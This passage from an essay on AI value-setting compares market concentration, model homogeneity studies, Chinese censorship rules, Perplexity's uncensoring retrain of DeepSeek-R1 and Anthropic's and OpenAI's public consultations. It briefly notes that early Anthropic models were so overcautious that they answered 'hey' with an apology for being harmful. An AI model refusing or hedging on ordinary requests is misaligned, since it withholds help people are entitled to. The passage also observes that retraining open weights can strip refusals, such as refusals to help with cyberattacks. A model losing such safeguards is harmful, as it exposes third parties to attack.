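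Splitting the leading developers into smaller ones would not clearly reduce this influence, because the Pentagon would be more likely to find a willing supplier. Limits on the government itself would reduce it more directly. Lin could review the blacklisting because the government had to produce a record of its reasons, which turned out to be weak. But if the government makes a request privately before a model's release, there may be no record for a judge to examine, and a developer that wants permission to launch has little reason to complain.

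## Attempts to bring more people's values into models

Breaking up the leading developers might do little to weaken the US government's influence over them, but it could still be worthwhile if it gave users a wider choice of values. However, economists studying radio found that more owners do not always bring more variety.

### What radio mergers did to variety

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner explained why a single owner might offer more variety than competing ones. Suppose a town has 1,000 radio listeners: 600 want only type A programmes, 250 only type B and 150 only type C. Two rival stations will both broadcast A, because half of A's audience is 300 and B would attract only 250. A company that owned both stations would gain nothing by splitting A's audience, so it would broadcast A on one and B on the other and reach 850 people. With three stations, a single owner would serve everyone,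 while rivals would broadcast A, A and B. It would take six rivals to be sure that one of them chose C.

This result depends on listeners having no second choice. If fans of B and C would put up with A when nothing else was on, a single owner could reach all 1,000 people with one station and would have no reason to broadcast B or C. Five competing stations would not all choose A, because each would get 200 listeners and any of them could get 250 by switching to B.

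Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel tested the argument on the mergers that followed a 1996 US law letting companies own more radio stations in the same city. In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), they found that mergers discouraged new stations but increased the number of formats, such as country or jazz, relative to the number of stations. Their evidence that the total number of formats rose was weaker. In a 2010 study of music radio, Andrew Sweeting found that merged companies made their own stations less alike but more like competitors' stations, so overall variety did not increase.

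A dominant AI developer could likewise offer several assistants to attract different users, but these could differ in style while sharing the same values. A company that owns a country station and a jazz station can broadcast the same news bulletin on both, and a developer can sell a cheerful assistant and a blunt one that both follow its specification. The station owner Steiner describes also cares only about the size of the audience, whereas the owner of a model may care what its users come to believe. And many people who dislike an assistant's values would probably still use it if they had no alternative, in which case a single owner has the least reason to offer variety.

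The broadcasting analogy also fails in the other direction, because a model can answer every user differently, while a station can broadcast only one programme at a time. One developer could therefore serve many tastes with a single model, within the limits it set.

### Different developers, similar answers

Having several developers adds little variety if their models all give the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely these matched, with 1 as a perfect match. Among 25 leading models, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek‑V3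 and OpenAI's GPT‑4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two other models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, although both came from Alibaba.

These scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the original study's main threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. This remaining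 similarity may not be specific to AI, but nobody collected people's answers to the same requests to check.

The best-known example from the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found 37 different comparisons, but 80.5% of the answers included a river. They also examined the original study's answers from 43 open-weight models and found rivers in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so these models were even more uniform than the two clusters suggest. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so asking for an unusual metaphor may be enough to get one.

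Similar metaphors are also weak evidence of similar values, since two models could both compare time to a river and still disagree about abortion. Researchers who have tested models' opinions directly have found differences between developers. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (first circulated in 2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe thousands of political figures and then judge how favourable each description was. Western and non-Western models disagreed about people involved in international conflicts, and Western models also differed from one another. The survey test by Collina and colleagues also suggests that models' opinions differ, since combining their answers could have helped only if the models disagreed.

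So models from different developers seem to differ more in politics than in style and imagination. This is somewhat reassuring about a market with several developers, but the differences help people only if some model comes close to their own views.

### Chinese models and what retraining can change

Chinese models add variety, but some of it comes from state censorship. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that could undermine state power or national unity. Under a technical standard published in 2024, they are to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to check that it refuses at least 95% of those they test.

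For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. A DeepSeek model refused 36% of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Training on China's already censored internet could explain part of the gap. The models tested are also older than those now in wide use. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported a similar gap, with DeepSeek's models repeating four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The agency has an interest in the comparison, and both tests covered subjects on which Chinese models were likely to do badly.

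These limits matter more now that app makers send so much of their work to Chinese open-weight models. A company that uses one to repair software may never ask it about Taiwan, but a school that uses it to teach history will, and pupils may not realise that an answer has left something out.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its restrictions. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek‑R1. Its staff identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 prompts about them and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions the original had avoided and reasoned as well as the original. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) later found that the full model resisted censorship, but that a compressed version, which needs less computing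 power, still gave some of the old refusals.

However, retraining corrects only what someone thinks to look for. It also gives control to whoever does the retraining, in this case Perplexity, which chose the 300 subjects. The same method can remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack as easily as its refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Most people will never retrain a model, so developers have also tried asking the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it.

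The 1,002 participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI after such people submitted confused suggestions in a pilot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

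Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project removed about three-quarters of them, mainly because they were duplicates, irrelevant, offensive or impossible to carry out through a constitution. That left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement as follows:

score = share of group 1 that agreed × share of group 2 that agreed

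The cut-off was 0.723. A statement that 90% of each group supported would score 0.81 and pass. One that everyone in the first group and 70% of the second supported would score 0.70 and fail, so either group could block a rule it disliked, but smaller minorities could not. If 95% of each group supported a statement, it would score about 0.90 and pass, even if the remaining 5% all belonged to the same religion and the rule offended their beliefs.

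The method favoured rules that few people disputed. One proposal put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the two groups, so the public constitution contained no rule on the question.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public text put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, for instance to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on behaviour to avoid.

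Huang and colleagues tested whether these differences mattered by training two small models in the same way except for the constitution. The Elo scores in the table work like the leaderboard scores described earlier.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (correct answers) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (correct answers) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
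| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were about equally capable. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means people would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just significant, while *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the experiment, reports no significant difference. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. It was also more likely to answer some factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused.

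The public constitution did not make the model's politics more representative. Both models' answers to opinion surveys were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The public model's answers were also 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. The models' shared lean may have come from their underlying data and human feedback, which were the same for both and which the participants had no chance to discuss.

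Some of the developer's choices affected behaviour more than the wording of the rules did. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for having been harmful. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the data that rewarded harmlessness. It also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later considered a mistake because some of the public's rules did not apply to any of those prompts. A rule about disability, for instance, has little effect if none of the training conversations involve disability.

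The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic continued to use its own constitution for Claude. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic decided whether to add the others, without a public vote. For the much longer constitution of 2026, it consulted outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Experts may notice problems that a survey would miss, but they do not represent the people who use Claude.

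### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI consulted people in more countries and applied some of the results to the rules for its main products. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons. OpenAI did not ask them to write rules or comment on the Model Spec. It then had GPT‑5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same answers by following the Spec. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

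The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI had already trained GPT‑5 on data about human preferences, so the model may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and many rules in the Spec are loose enough to justify several rankings.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then took the proposals through internal reviews, and the company adopted some and rejected or postponed others. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the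 final wording reflected what they meant.

One change OpenAI adopted concerned political writing. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new one explicitly allows content for a broad or unspecified audience whatever the subject, including a particular politician or party. Both forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI treats such a change as a clarification when it makes an existing principle clearer without replacing it. It warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority.

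LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI declined two more ambitious proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and better safeguards first.

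OpenAI's refusal on political messages was reasonable, but it exposed a weakness in the survey. A participant who sees one letter addressed to young farmers may find it harmless. A campaign that sends 10 million people different messages, each playing on the reader's fears, could damage an election, but participants can't see that risk by ranking four answers to one prompt. OpenAI could have explained the danger to them and asked again. Because it didn't, we can't know whether they would have agreed with the company.

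In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published a successor based on the same participants, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). *CoVal* contains about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote many of these criteria themselves and rated how much each one mattered. A shorter version keeps up to four popular criteria per prompt that do not conflict with one another.

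The researchers checked the criteria with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the answer that the criteria scored higher slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the group's combined ranking. They are therefore a fair guide to what this group liked on average, but a poor one to what any one person wants.

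CoVal makes it easier to check a developer's claim that its models reflect public opinion, because outsiders can read each criterion and remove those they reject. CoVal does not require OpenAI to train on any of the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score on the criteria is not always better, since popular criteria can conflict with safety or intellectual freedom.

### One model, many models or user control

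Consultations are one form of pluralistic value-setting, in which many groups with different values influence what models do. Two other forms are having many models with different values and letting users adjust a model within shared limits.

Changing a widely used model's default behaviour affects everyone who never changes the settings. But one default cannot suit people who disagree, and averaging their preferences can hide the disagreement. One of the CoVal prompts comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the short list of criteria, the model should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with that affirmation, but a parent with traditional religious beliefs would not consider it neutral, and participants from other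 countries might have written the opposite.

Supporters of public input can reply that a rule should need broad agreement across groups, as in Anthropic's experiment. This protects large minorities, but it leaves the developer to settle the most disputed questions. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would at least show people which choices the developer had made for them.

With many models, a group does not have to win a vote to get the behaviour it wants. But developers may all compete for the largest group of users and leave small groups without a suitable model, as in Steiner's example. Open weights make this problem less serious because a group can retrain an existing model instead of paying for a new one. For a religious community of 50,000 people, training a new model for $5 billion would cost $100,000 per member, while retraining an existing one for $1 million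 would cost $20 per member. The community would still depend on some company to keep publishing good weights, and its model could keep biases from the original that nobody had thought to test for.

Giving users control over a model's behaviour avoids both a vote and the expense of retraining. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to letting people customise its models while keeping guardrails against real harm. Someone could ask for blunt criticism, religious advice or no moral commentary. The main objection is that a model can serve its user faithfully while harming other people. *What are human values* (2024) gives the example of a political campaign whose model does exactly what the campaign asks. Under pressure from its opponents, the campaign may use methods of persuasion so powerful that they damage public debate.

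Shared limits are the answer to that objection, and OpenAI already sets some. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* forbids campaigns from using its models for individualised messages, even if a person reviews each one. But the developer or the public still has to choose the limits. User control is also worth less to people who never use it. OpenAI acknowledges that defaults are powerful, so it consulted the public about them as well as offering custom personalities.

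The three approaches suit different decisions. Users are the best judges of tone, length and how much moral advice they want, since they bear most of the consequences. Limits on political targeting protect people outside the conversation, so those people should have a say in the limits, and a single user should not be able to remove them. Having several developers supports both user control and public consultation, because users can leave a company that offers too little control or ignores what the public has told it. A dominant developer could run the same consultation but would have less to lose by ignoring the results.

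So far, developers have decided how much influence each consultation has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped, and in March 2026 OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment as one way to achieve this. About 1,000 people took part in the survey, roughly one for every million weekly users of ChatGPT today. A small, well-chosen sample can represent a large population, so the number of participants matters less than their lack of authority. They could not put a question on the agenda, see the arguments made in the internal review or appeal its decisions.

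A stronger consultation would give them some of those powers. A developer could let a panel choose some of the questions, hear from experts on both sides and require the developer to publish an answer to each recommendation. A law could make the panel's decisions binding for a narrow set of rules, such as those on political persuasion. But if officials chose the members, the government could use the panel to pressure the developer. Choosing members by lot, as courts choose jurors, would make that harder.
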